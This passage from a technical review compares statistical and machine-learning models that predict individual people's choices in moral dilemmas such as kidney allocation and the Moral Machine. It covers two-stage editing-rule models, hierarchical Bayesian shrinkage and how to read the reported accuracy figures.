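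Keswani and colleagues also doubt that rules alone are enough. Covering every moral situation might take an unmanageable number of rules, and each person would need their own thresholds. They suggest combining rules with linear models, for example by using a linear model when a person's rules don't determine the choice.

### The two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the interview study, developed such a combination. Their model first converts each feature value into a score, using a rule learned from the person's answers. It then adds up the scores and compares the totals. They derive this form from five axioms, or assumptions about how a person's choice probabilities fit together:

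- *Complementarity*: swapping the two patients doesn't change who is chosen.
- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
- *Codomain span*: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the first is chosen with that probability.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: the effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each on its own.
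- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same holds except for designated context features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three together imply that each patient has a single score and that the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the fourth splits each patient's score into a separate contribution from every feature:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big[h_i(x_{A,i}) - h_i(x_{B,i})\big]\right).$$

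Here $x_{A,i}$ is Patient A's value on feature $i$, and $h_i$ is the learned rule for that feature, which Cousins and colleagues call an editing rule. The function $\sigma$ can be the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry rule, or another curve of similar shape. If every editing rule is a straight line, $h_i(x) = w_i x$, the formula becomes the linear logistic regression of the previous section when $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and probit regression when $\sigma$ is the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$.

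The editing rules can be nonlinear. For the person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the model could learn scores of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 for zero, one and two dependents, and scores of 0, 1 and 2 for one, two and three decades of life. A then leads by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in the first of the mirror-image comparisons and by 1 in the second, where the scores for dependents cancel out. The model predicts A both times, with probabilities of 62% and 73%.

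When the features have only a few values, a linear model could represent the same scores with an added column for each step, such as "at least one dependent" and "at least two dependents". With the two-stage model, nobody has to guess in advance which steps a person cares about. Cousins and colleagues require each editing rule to move in only one direction, so a second dependent may add nothing but can't undo the benefit of the first.

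They tested the method on five simulated decision-makers, each answering 1,000 comparisons by a fixed procedure. The first, DM1, awards points as follows:

1. The patient who would gain more years of life gets one point.
2. Each patient with any dependents gets one point.
3. Each patient who has waited more than six years gets one point.
4. DM1 adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to the difference in points, and chooses A if the result is positive.

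Suppose A has one dependent, has waited eight years and would gain ten years of life, while B has three dependents, has waited two years and would gain five. A leads by three points to one, and DM1 chooses A with a probability of $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. That probability would be the same if B had waited six years, but at seven years B would get another point and it would drop to 84%. In a linear model, every extra year of waiting has the same effect. The fitted two-stage model showed both of DM1's thresholds, at one dependent and at six years of waiting.

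It can't match DM1 perfectly, though, because DM1 gives the point for life gained to whoever would gain more, whether the advantage is one year or twenty. Scoring each patient separately can't reproduce this, because if moving from a low to a medium value adds one point and moving from medium to high adds another, then moving from low to high must add two. The fifth simulated decision-maker, DM5, uses only tallying, so this limitation affects every feature. That may be why DM5 was the only one for whom the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and a neural network. The model's success on the other four is also less surprising given that Cousins and colleagues drew on the same interviews for the simulated rules and for the model's design.

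The model fitted to each real participant could use one context feature. If that feature is age, the model learns a separate set of editing rules for each age group, so dependents can raise a young patient's score but leave an older patient's unchanged. The context always comes from the patient being scored, not from a comparison of the two patients, so the model still can't represent the rule of the interviewee who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

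To choose the context feature, Cousins and colleagues held out 20% of a person's training answers, fitted the model once with each candidate feature, and kept the one with the lowest error on the held-out answers. In Study One, the choice between four candidates rests on about 54 answers, so a lead of a few percentage points could easily be luck. The more flexible two-stage model also has more to estimate. In Study One it has eight free scores without a context feature and 20 with one, whereas a linear model has four weights. To limit overfitting, the researchers added a small penalty for editing rules that differ between contexts.

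The axioms justify the model's general form better than its use for any particular respondent. Codomain span can't hold in Study One, because 81 patients can't produce every probability between 0 and 1. The proof also rules out choices made with complete certainty, which excludes anyone who follows a strict lexicographic rule without error. Weak transitivity alone is compatible with preferences that have no single underlying score, as Cousins and colleagues say, but their theorem shows that the first three axioms together produce such a score. Those axioms therefore exclude the circular preferences that tallying and "close enough" rules can create. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate these conditions, and leave open whether a model should copy a person's actual process or an idealised version of it.

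### Random forests and neural networks

More flexible learners drop most of these restrictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is fitted to a random resample of the person's answers, usually with a random subset of features considered at each split. Because the trees place their steps in different positions, the average is smoother than any single tree's predictions. Cousins and colleagues used 100 trees per person.

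A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. With enough units, a network can approximate thresholds, trade-offs, interactions between features and even circular preferences, without the researcher having to specify any of them. The networks in Cousins and colleagues' comparison had two layers of ten units. With eight inputs (four features for each patient in Study One), such a network has 211 adjustable numbers, and there were only about 268 training answers per person to fit them. Many different settings of those numbers will fit the training answers about equally well but predict different choices for new pairs.

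Like single trees, forests and networks can give inconsistent answers when the patients swap places. A network can avoid this by scoring each patient separately and applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the difference between the scores, as another of Cousins and colleagues' benchmarks did. This guarantees symmetry, but because each patient again gets a single score, the model can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

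Smeele and colleagues report that machine learning generally predicts choices better than economists' standard models. However, the 84 machine-learning studies in their review were not limited to moral choices, and most comparisons used only the simplest standard model. The review gives good reason to try flexible learners on moral dilemmas, but little evidence about how well they predict choices there.

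The flexibility also makes the models hard to interpret. A person can look at a short tree or a plot of editing rules and object that it misrepresents them, but a single weight in a network or a single tree in a forest has no comparable meaning. Software can generate explanations afterwards, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that people would trust them, because such models process information so differently from humans.

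A readable model can also mislead. Fitting always returns one rule, so a simple tree may describe someone who has never settled on one way of deciding. Some of the interviewees seemed to change strategy from one comparison to the next. Flanigan and Si point out that the rule that best imitates a person's forced choices hides where that person is indifferent or torn between several rules.

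## What is gained by borrowing from other people's answers?

A Moral Machine visitor answers 13 dilemmas, far too few to reliably estimate separate weights for twenty kinds of character. Other visitors' answers can supply some of the missing information. If nearly everybody saves people before pets, a model can reasonably predict that a new visitor will too, until that visitor's own answers suggest otherwise.

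A hierarchical Bayesian model borrows from other people's answers by treating each person's weights as a draw from a group distribution and estimating the weights and the distribution together. Marketing researchers were already using such models to estimate individual customers' tastes when Huber and Train (2001) described them, and economists had a non-Bayesian method for the same purpose. Freedman's kidney model estimated the group distribution but not individual weights.

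### Kim and colleagues' model

Kim and colleagues first reduce the number of weights. Their table for converting 24 counts into 18 abstract features is a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones. If $\Theta$ is the list of counts for one outcome, person $i$'s utility for that outcome is

$$u_i(\Theta) = w_i^{\top} A\,\Theta ,$$

and the Bradley-Terry rule then gives the probability of swerving. A female doctor's value is then the sum of the weights on "female", "doctor" and any other features she has. An answer about her therefore also carries information about other women and other doctors. The cost is that the model can't give female doctors any value other than that sum.

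The individual weights come from a normal distribution for the group $g$:

$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(w^g, \Sigma^g).$$

The list $w^g$ contains the group's mean weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ shows how much people differ on each weight, and the other entries show how the weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that values infants highly also values pregnant women highly. Suppose both weights have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If we know from someone's answers that their weight on infants is 1 above the group mean, the model predicts that their weight on pregnancy is 0.8 above its mean, even if they have never judged a dilemma involving a pregnant woman. The variance of their pregnancy weight falls from 1 to 0.36.

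The group's parameters need prior distributions of their own:

$$w^g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma^g), \qquad \Sigma^g \sim \mathrm{LKJ}(2).$$

The LKJ distribution, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, is a standard prior for correlations, and the value 2 mildly favours weak ones. The prior on the group mean is odd, because the same $\Sigma^g$ controls both how far the mean lies from zero and how far individuals lie from the mean. The model therefore initially gives a low probability to a strong moral consensus, in which people agree closely on a weight far from zero. Answers from many people will override this assumption, but answers from four people may not.

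Bayes' rule combines everything. With $p_{it}$ for the predicted probability that person $i$ swerves in dilemma $t$, and $y_{it}$ for the recorded choice,

$$P(w, w^g, \Sigma^g \mid \Theta, Y) \;\propto\; \prod_{i,t} p_{it}^{\,y_{it}} (1-p_{it})^{1-y_{it}} \;\prod_i P(w_i \mid w^g, \Sigma^g)\; P(w^g)\, P(\Sigma^g).$$

The first product is the likelihood that ordinary logistic regression maximises. The second penalises individual weights that lie far from the group mean. In one illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. They had to estimate 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means and 171 variances and covariances, which is far more unknowns than answers. The fit is possible only because the group distribution constrains the individual weights.

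### How far the group pulls each estimate

A hierarchical model pulls a person's weights towards the group mean, rather than towards zero as regularisation does. This pull is called shrinkage, and the model estimates its strength from how much people differ.

With a single weight, the estimate is approximately a weighted average of what the person's own answers indicate and the group mean $m$:

$$\hat{w} = B\,\hat{w}_{\text{own}} + (1-B)\,m, \qquad B = \frac{nI}{nI + 1/\tau^2} .$$

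Here $n$ is the number of answers, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the weight across the group, and $I$ is the information per answer. In the logistic model, $I = p(1-p)d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the options and $p$ is the choice probability. If the patients differ by one dependent and the person chooses the patient with more dependents 72% of the time, $I$ is about 0.2.

With a group variance of 1, eight such answers give $B = 1.6/2.6$, so the person's own data get 62% of the weight in the estimate. After 300 answers, they get 98%. If the group mean is 0.8 and the person's own answers alone give an estimate of 2.0, the combined estimate is 1.54 after eight answers and 1.98 after 300.

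| Variance across the group | Own share after 8 answers | Own share after 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (people are similar) | 29% | 94% |
| 1 | 62% | 98% |
| 4 (people differ widely) | 86% | 99.6% |

Under the same approximation, with a group variance of 1, using the group mean for everybody gives an expected squared error of 1. Using eight of the person's own answers gives 0.63, and combining them with the group mean gives 0.38, which is 38% lower than with the person's answers alone. After 300 answers, adding the group mean reduces the error by less than 2%. Cousins and colleagues had about 268 training answers per person in Study One, so they probably lost little by fitting a separate linear model to each person. Their two-stage model with a context feature might have gained more from borrowing, because it has 20 scores to estimate and each rests on fewer answers.

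### The Moral Machine test

Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people from 10,000 randomly selected visitors, trained on everyone's first eight answers and predicted the last five. They compared the hierarchical model with three benchmarks.

| Model | Weights | What one person's answers contribute to predictions for another |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, by character | 24, shared by everyone | Everything |
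| Pooled, by abstract feature | 18, shared by everyone | Everything |
| Separate individuals | 18 per person | Nothing |
| Hierarchical | 18 per person | The group's means, variances and covariances |

As the samples grew, the hierarchical model and both pooled models became more accurate. The separate models did not, because the number of other people has no effect on them. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating them in the text, so the test is better evidence for a ranking and a trend than for any particular figure. Accuracy is also very noisy in the smallest samples, where four people provide only 20 held-out answers and the standard error for one sample is about 10 percentage points.

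The gap between the two pooled models isolates the benefit of describing characters by abstract features. The most important gap for per-person prediction is between the feature-based pooled model and the hierarchical model, because it reflects individual differences. The gap between the separate models and the hierarchical one measures the benefit of using other people's answers, but it combines several benefits. A separate model starts with every weight near zero, so after eight answers it may not even have learned the common preference for saving humans before animals. A pooled model would supply that preference just as well. Kim and colleagues would have needed a hierarchical model without covariances to find out what the covariances add.

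They also treated each sample as a single group, although they describe groups as countries or cultures with shared norms. The test therefore shows that borrowing answers from random visitors to the same website helps, but not whether a Danish respondent's answers are easier to predict from other Danes' answers than from everyone's.

### A second moral dataset

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, rebuilt the hierarchical model for a German virtual-reality study, partly out of concern that Moral Machine visitors treat the site as a game. In the study, 201 people drove a simulated car through 24 test dilemmas, choosing between two lanes that both contained obstacles. The obstacles were male figures of different ages, and some dilemmas put the driver's own life at stake. The model predicted 82% of individual decisions correctly, more than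 either of two benchmarks.

One benchmark gave all six features equal weight for everyone. Sivill takes its poor performance as evidence that individuals have their own moral principles, but a single set of fitted weights shared by everyone could also beat equal weights. The other benchmark was not hierarchical, and Sivill doesn't make clear whether it used one set of weights for everyone or fitted each person separately. The result confirms that the method transfers to another driving task, but it can't show how much of the 82% depends on individual differences.

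Sivill's experiments with the priors are more informative. Kim and colleagues had assumed that people vary little around the group norm. Accuracy improved significantly when Sivill replaced this assumption with a half-Cauchy prior, which allows much wider variation. It also improved when Sivill made the prior on correlations less restrictive. In the one-weight example, a group variance that is too small lets the group dominate each estimate, as in the first row of the table.

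Sivill also tried using each person's own stated principles. After the drive, participants had rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from one to seven. Setting the centre of each person's prior halfway between the group mean and these ratings raised accuracy to 85.5%, the best result in the paper. Accuracy varied a lot between splits of the data, so the stated principles may have helped with some people much more than others.

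The abstract features are harder to choose when the dilemmas have less in common. Sivill applied the model to 224 people's answers about 20 scenarios, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven, then fell, and the fitting procedure failed to converge with eleven features.

### Individual, pooled and hierarchical fits compared

Choices about money give a clearer numerical comparison. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, reanalysed the choices of 64 people who each faced 138 pairs of lotteries, and another 138 a week later. They fitted two models of risky choice to the first week's choices and used them to predict the second week's. The models were cumulative prospect theory, with seven parameters per person, and the transfer-of-attention-exchange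 model (TAX), with four.

They report deviance, which is twice the total log loss, so dividing by 276 gives the log loss per choice.

| Prediction based on | Prospect theory | TAX |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average parameters | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| The person's own first-week choices | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical estimates for that person | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 50% for every choice | 0.69 | 0.69 |

(For prospect theory, the paper's text attaches the group figure to the wrong method, but the surrounding discussion makes sense only with the labels reversed.)

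Parameters typical of the group predicted a person's choices about as well as parameters fitted to 138 of that person's own choices. The hierarchical fit did slightly better than either. The group figures slightly overstate accuracy because the average included the person being predicted.

The individual and hierarchical fits were practically equal on another measure, the average probability assigned to the option the person chose. Scheibehenne and Pachur then repeated the analysis for TAX with a random 10% of the first-week choices, or 14 per person. The hierarchical fit now scored about 4% higher than the individual fit on this measure. This matches the one-weight example, although people may differ more or less in their attitudes to risk than in their moral priorities.

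The method of pooling also matters. When Scheibehenne and Pachur averaged the individual fits and used the result to predict a new person's choices, log loss rose to 0.68 for prospect theory, about as bad as giving every option 50%, and to 0.76 for TAX, which is worse. A few people with extreme estimates had made the averaged model's predictions far too confident. Noothigattu and colleagues' averaged model of society could have the same problem.

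Health researchers often rely on hierarchical models to estimate individual weights from short surveys. *Preferences for mobile HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis delivery among young men* derives them from nine choices per person. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* justifies the method by its greater precision in small samples. *Preferences of patients with chronic low back pain about nonsurgical treatments* applies three models to the same choices: one with shared weights, one that sorts patients into a few classes with different weights, and a hierarchical one that gives each patient their own weights. Greater precision is a reason to expect better predictions, but only tests on held-out choices can confirm that expectation.

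Researchers can also work with few answers without borrowing. *A simple method for estimating preference parameters for individuals* (Frischknecht, Eckert and colleagues, 2014) fits a logistic choice model to as little as one person's data, with weaker assumptions about the distribution of weights than hierarchical Bayes needs. That could suit a researcher who has only one respondent, or who doubts that the other respondents are a fair guide to the person being modelled.

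### Unusual people and the wrong group

Shrinkage lowers the average error across a group but can raise it for some members. In the earlier example, the weight on dependents has a group mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1. A member who mildly prefers patients without dependents might have a true weight of −0.4. After eight answers, this person's combined estimate averages 0.06 and has the wrong sign 55% of the time, compared with 31% for an estimate based only on their own answers. After 300 answers, the combined estimate averages −0.38 and the problem has almost disappeared.

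In this example, borrowing increases the expected squared error for anyone whose true weight is more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the group mean, which is roughly one person in ten. With 18 independent weights, about six people in seven would be that unusual on at least one. Borrowing would still improve predictions overall for most of them, but it would worsen predictions of the judgments where they disagree with the majority, which is where a per-person model is most useful.

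Extreme estimates are sometimes accurate. When Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted TAX to each person's lottery choices separately, estimates of choice sensitivity, meaning how reliably a person picks the option that the model scores higher, had a correlation of 0.74 between the two weeks. With the hierarchical fit, the correlation fell to 0.29, because the estimates for several people who were highly consistent in both weeks were pulled toward the group. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute this to a trade-off between two of the model's parameters, which made each hard to estimate and so gave the group more influence.

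Hierarchical estimates still changed less from week to week in absolute terms, and *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* also reports more reliable individual estimates. So a method can produce steadier estimates while making people harder to tell apart.

The normal distribution makes this worse by treating extreme weights as very improbable. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* points out that there is no reason to assume tastes are symmetrically distributed. Sivill tried a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme weights. It gave the highest accuracy on one split of the data when combined with the half-Cauchy prior, but that prior alone gave steadier results across splits.

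Assigning a person to the wrong group can distort their estimate more than an ordinary group distorts the estimates of its unusual members. Suppose a researcher assigns someone with a true weight of −2 to a group with a mean of 2 and a variance of only 0.25. After eight answers, the expected estimate is 0.86, so the model gives a 70% probability to a choice that the person would make only 12% of the time. A large group that also included people with weights near −2 would have a much higher variance, so it would pull the estimate toward its mean much less. A broad group is therefore safer when nobody knows where a person belongs, although it helps less.

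Researchers can also let the person's choices determine the group. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which concerns adapting AI systems to their users, uses this approach as one of its comparison methods. Until a new user makes a choice, predictions come from a model pooled over all earlier users. The user then joins whichever group best predicts their choices so far, if it predicts them well enough, and otherwise stays alone. Applied to moral dilemmas, this rule would stop a dissenter's estimates from being pulled towards a group that clearly doesn't fit. But eight answers may not be enough to tell a dissenter from someone who made a few careless choices.

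A language model could also stand in for the group, since its training included many people's moral opinions, but its preferences may still differ from theirs. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose between patients described by age, drinking habits and dependents, and one Claude 3.5 model favoured patients with fewer dependents, unlike the human respondents. If a prediction started from that model's preferences, a typical person's first few answers would be needed just to correct that difference.

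## How accurate are individually fitted models, and does the model class matter?

In the kidney surveys, a model fitted to one person's answers typically predicts about nine in ten of the answers left out of the fitting. A plain linear utility model does this about as well as far more complex ones. The main evidence comes from Cousins and colleagues, who tested twelve methods on the same 15 people from Study One and 40 from Study Two, averaging accuracy on the held-out answers over 20 random splits of each person's answers. They ran the same test on the five simulated decision-makers.

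| Method | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, cross-entropy loss | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage model, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Linear support vector machine | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Elastic net | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
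| Generalised additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| "Bradley-Terry" | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The linear support vector machine is another weighted sum, fitted with a different penalty for errors. A generalised additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds the results. The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the five training comparisons most similar to the new one and copies the majority answer.

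The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, so it is fitted to response times as well as choices. The simulated decision-makers have no response times, so one cell is empty. For the real participants, the model was no more accurate than logistic regression, despite the extra information.

### The row called "Bradley-Terry"

A reader could easily misread the last row as showing that weighted sums work in Study One but drop to 78% accuracy in Study Two, because Boerstler and colleagues, who collected the data, use the name "Bradley-Terry" for a linear model.

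For the "Bradley-Terry" row, Cousins and colleagues used a two-layer neural network to score each patient and then applied the Bradley-Terry rule to the two scores. The linear Bradley-Terry model is in the row called logistic regression, because logistic regression on feature differences uses the same formula. That linear model scored 89% in Study Two, so assuming linearity doesn't explain the 12-point gap between the "Bradley-Terry" row and the two-stage model.

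The neural scoring function's poor accuracy is harder to explain. A neural network can approximate a weighted sum very closely, so a well-trained one shouldn't finish 11 points behind logistic regression on the same answers. It may have overfitted, since Study Two had only about 231 training answers per person, or its training settings may have been unsuitable. But the ordinary neural network reached 86% on the same data, even though it doesn't treat the two patients symmetrically. The scoring function's 78% is therefore probably due more to how this network was set up than to a general weakness of neural scoring.

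### How large a gap means anything

For one person in Study One, a single split leaves about 115 held-out answers. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{115}} \approx 2.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A one-point gap between two models of the same person therefore means very little. Averaging over 20 splits adds limited precision because every split reuses the same 383 or so answers. Each answer is held out about six times, but those six predictions aren't separate pieces of evidence. At best, averaging reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, which is what 383 separate test answers would give. Treating the splits as 20 independent experiments would give a standard error of 0.6 points and make chance differences look significant.

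The averages in the table are more precise because they combine many people. For most methods, Cousins and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, apparently across participants, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 1.5 points in Study One and 0.8 in Study Two. The two-stage model and logistic regression tie in Study One, and the two-stage model leads by one point in Study Two. This lead could easily be luck, and it could also be partly rounding, since the published figures of 90% and 89% could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two points apart before rounding.

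The decision tree's deficit is much harder to dismiss. The table below compares three methods with the cross-entropy version of the two-stage model. The standard errors are calculated as if the averages came from separate groups of people, which probably overstates the uncertainty.

| | Gap in Study One | Standard error | Gap in Study Two | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7 points | 2.2 | 11 points | 1.2 |
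| Random forest | 4 points | 2.0 | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Neural network | 1 point | 2.0 | 4 points | 1.2 |

Single trees did worse in both studies. Forests and neural networks did clearly worse only in Study Two, where each patient had five features instead of four and the models had fewer answers per person to learn from.

A paired test would use the data better, but it still couldn't settle a one-point difference for a single person. It compares two models on the same held-out answers and counts only those on which they disagree, since the rest can't favour either one. Suppose the two-stage model and logistic regression disagree on 6 of a person's 115 held-out answers, and the two-stage model gets 4 of them right, a lead of 1.7 percentage points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. Only a 6–0 split, a lead of 5.2 points, would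 pass the usual 5% threshold.

Comparing the two models across people might reveal a one-point difference in accuracy. The researcher would calculate the gap between the models for each person and average the gaps. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 2 points, their average over 40 people would have a standard error of 0.3 points, and a true one-point lead would stand out clearly. Cousins and colleagues don't report such a test, although their data would allow it. They do plot each person's accuracy, and they describe the two-stage model as comparable to logistic regression for every real participant. The averages therefore don't seem to hide a group of people for whom the linear model fails badly.

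### Why the linear model is hard to beat

This is a little surprising, because many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed described thresholds that a weighted sum can't represent. But a linear model can get a threshold wrong and still predict nearly every choice, which partly explains the result.

Take the person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, with scores of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 for zero, one and two dependents, and scores of 0, 1 and 2 for one, two and three decades of life gained. Suppose they ignore drinking and crimes. A linear model with weights of 0.8 per dependent and 1 per decade misrepresents this person, yet it favours the wrong patient only when one patient has a single dependent, the other has none, and the childless patient would gain exactly one more decade. That happens in 4 of the 81 possible combinations, or about 5% of random comparisons. (When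 two patients tie on this person's scores, no model can do better than a guess.)

The loss in accuracy is smaller still. In those comparisons the person's own scores differ by only 0.5, so under the Bradley-Terry rule they choose the patient with the dependent 62% of the time, and the linear model is right the other 38%. Getting the threshold wrong therefore lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points on 5% of the comparisons, or about 1.2 points overall. A gap of that size would barely show in the table, even if everybody in the survey used such a threshold.

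Extra flexibility can also reduce accuracy. The generalised additive model and the two-stage model can both fit a curved response to each feature, but only the two-stage model requires each curve to move in one direction. The generalised additive model scored 87% and 84% in the two studies, against 90% in both for the two-stage model, and its accuracy varied more from person to person. The models also differ in other ways, such as the two-stage model's context feature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this constraint. Still, with a few hundred answers per person, ruling out implausible patterns seems to help more than allowing additional ones.

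### The same surveys with a better forest

The ranking in the table also depends on each method's inputs. Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests to individuals in the same two surveys and report average accuracies of 91% and 89%. These are 5 and 4 points higher than the accuracies of Cousins and colleagues' forests, and level with the best models in the table. Boerstler and colleagues gave their forests the two patients' features and the differences between those features. Cousins and colleagues gave theirs only the features, so each tree needed many splits to compare the patients.

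The input is the most likely reason for the gap, although the two results aren't fully comparable. Boerstler and colleagues included more people, and Cousins and colleagues list fewer values per feature for Study Two than the original survey had, so they may have merged some levels.

Boerstler and colleagues also don't make clear how they tested these forests. They describe shuffling each person's answers 30 times and scoring a held-out portion, but only for a separate check on whether random variation in training changed their results. The 91% and 89% are probably not training-set figures, because a random forest with standard settings reproduces nearly all the answers it was trained on. The repeated comparisons may have raised the averages, since the same pair could appear in both the training and test data. But the increase would probably be one percentage point at most, because these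 comparisons made up only a tenth of the answers in Study One and a fifth in Study Two.

If the forests' results hold up, much of the random forest's deficit in the table comes from how the data were coded, not from the model class. The same could be true of single trees, but neither study ran that comparison on these surveys.

Accuracy also varied far more between people than between the leading methods. In Study One, the forests' accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%, and was 93% or more for 12 of the 19 people. In Study Two, it ranged from 72% to 96%, and was below 80% for four people. These differences between people are too large to come from small test sets alone.

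Changing the model class doesn't necessarily improve predictions for people who are hard to predict. The two-stage model seems well suited to one Study One participant, whom Cousins and colleagues call P4, because P4's fitted rules contain two patterns that a linear model can't represent. Having one dependent instead of none matters much more than having two instead of one, and life gained counts only when a patient has no dependents. Yet the two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the decision tree. The fitted rules give a readable account of nonlinear reasoning, but the 2-point advantage over logistic regression is little evidence of better prediction, since the reported spreads are 5 points for the two-stage model and 4 for logistic regression.

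### A decision-maker whose rule is known

Nobody knows the true rule behind a real person's choices, so nobody can measure how far each model falls short of it. The rule is known for DM1, a simulated decision-maker that awards one point each for gaining more years of life, having dependents and having waited more than six years, then adds noise. The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's held-out choices, logistic regression 74% and the decision tree 68%.

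All three scores are low compared with the 90% for real people, but much of the gap comes from DM1's noise. To estimate roughly how much, suppose two thirds of the simulated patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and no two patients tie on life gained. The patient who would gain more years then scores anywhere from three points above the other patient to one point below.

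| Lead of the patient who gains more years | Share of comparisons | Chance that DM1 chooses this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 points | 25.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 point | 38.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 points | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| −1 point | 5.6% | 15.9% |

Someone who knew DM1's rule perfectly, and always predicted the patient with more points, would be right about 80% of the time. The two-stage model is 4 percentage points below that ceiling, logistic regression 6 and the tree 12. Replacing logistic regression with the two-stage model therefore adds 2 percentage points of accuracy, while replacing it with the tree loses 6.

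Even the two points are uncertain, because each split holds out 300 of DM1's 1,000 answers, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. A simulation can produce as many answers as the researcher wants, so a much larger test set would easily have settled the question.

The same table implies that a predictor that always chose the patient with more years to gain would be right about 76% of the time, which matches the two-stage model. A linear model can express this rule by putting a positive weight on life gained and zero on everything else. The fitted logistic regression may have scored lower because it maximises likelihood instead of accuracy, or because the simulated patients had a different mix of features from the one assumed here.

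The two-stage model did recover DM1's thresholds, which is valuable for understanding how DM1 decides but of very little use for predicting its choices.

The other four simulated decision-makers follow their rules without noise and choose at random only when the rule leaves a tie. Excluding DM1 from the published averages gives an accuracy of roughly 92% for the two-stage model, 88% for logistic regression and 86% for decision trees. So model class makes a larger difference when a person follows a nonlinear rule consistently. The real participants show no gap of that size between the two-stage and linear models. Perhaps they combine features more additively than the simulated rules do, or their own variability hides the difference, as noise partly does for DM1. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

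### Per-person models outside the kidney surveys

Accuracy figures from other settings aren't directly comparable. Sivill's 82% for simulated driving dilemmas, for example, comes from far fewer answers per person and a different mix of easy and hard cases, so it doesn't show that people are less predictable in that setting.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes individual models for a decision with real consequences. The project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. A dispatcher decides which organisation gets each donation. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer areas with less. The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations, and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

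Each participant first compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance, poverty rate and when the organisation last received a donation. The researchers fitted a linear utility model with normally distributed noise to these answers, the same basic form that Noothigattu and colleagues used. Participants who wanted more control could also write their own model by scoring the features. If their views had changed by then, they answered new comparisons and the researchers retrained the fitted model.

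The participants then saw both models, along with examples of their decisions, and chose the one that represented them better. This test differs from held-out accuracy because a person might choose the model they wrote, which expresses the policy they endorse, even if the fitted model better predicts their choices in particular cases. The retraining step also exposes a problem with any accuracy figure. Lee and colleagues wanted the comparisons to help people work out what they believed. If the comparisons do that, a model trained on the early answers will mispredict the later ones, although neither the model nor the person has made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

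### What the 98.2% in the Moral Machine study measures

The highest figure in this literature is the 98.2% that Noothigattu and colleagues report for their Moral Machine system. It doesn't measure whether any of the system's 1.3 million individual models predicted a person's choice.

The researchers used the voters' average weights as a summary model because a car couldn't consult 1.3 million models in an emergency. They wanted to know how much this shortcut changed the outcome, so they generated 3,000 test dilemmas and found two winners for each:

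1. The summary model's winner is the option with the higher score under the averaged weights.
2. To find the individual models' winner, the researchers repeatedly drew a voter at random, sampled a ranking of the options from that voter's fitted model, and applied a voting rule called the Borda count to all the sampled rankings. With two options, this amounts to a majority vote.

The summary model, which averages the voters' weights, chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten. The two can differ because averaging gives more influence to voters with extreme weights. Suppose three voters' models give score differences of +1, +1 and −3 between options A and B. The average is −0.33, so the summary model chooses B. But the individual models give A probabilities of 84%, 84% and 0.1%, which average 56%, so the vote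 goes to A.

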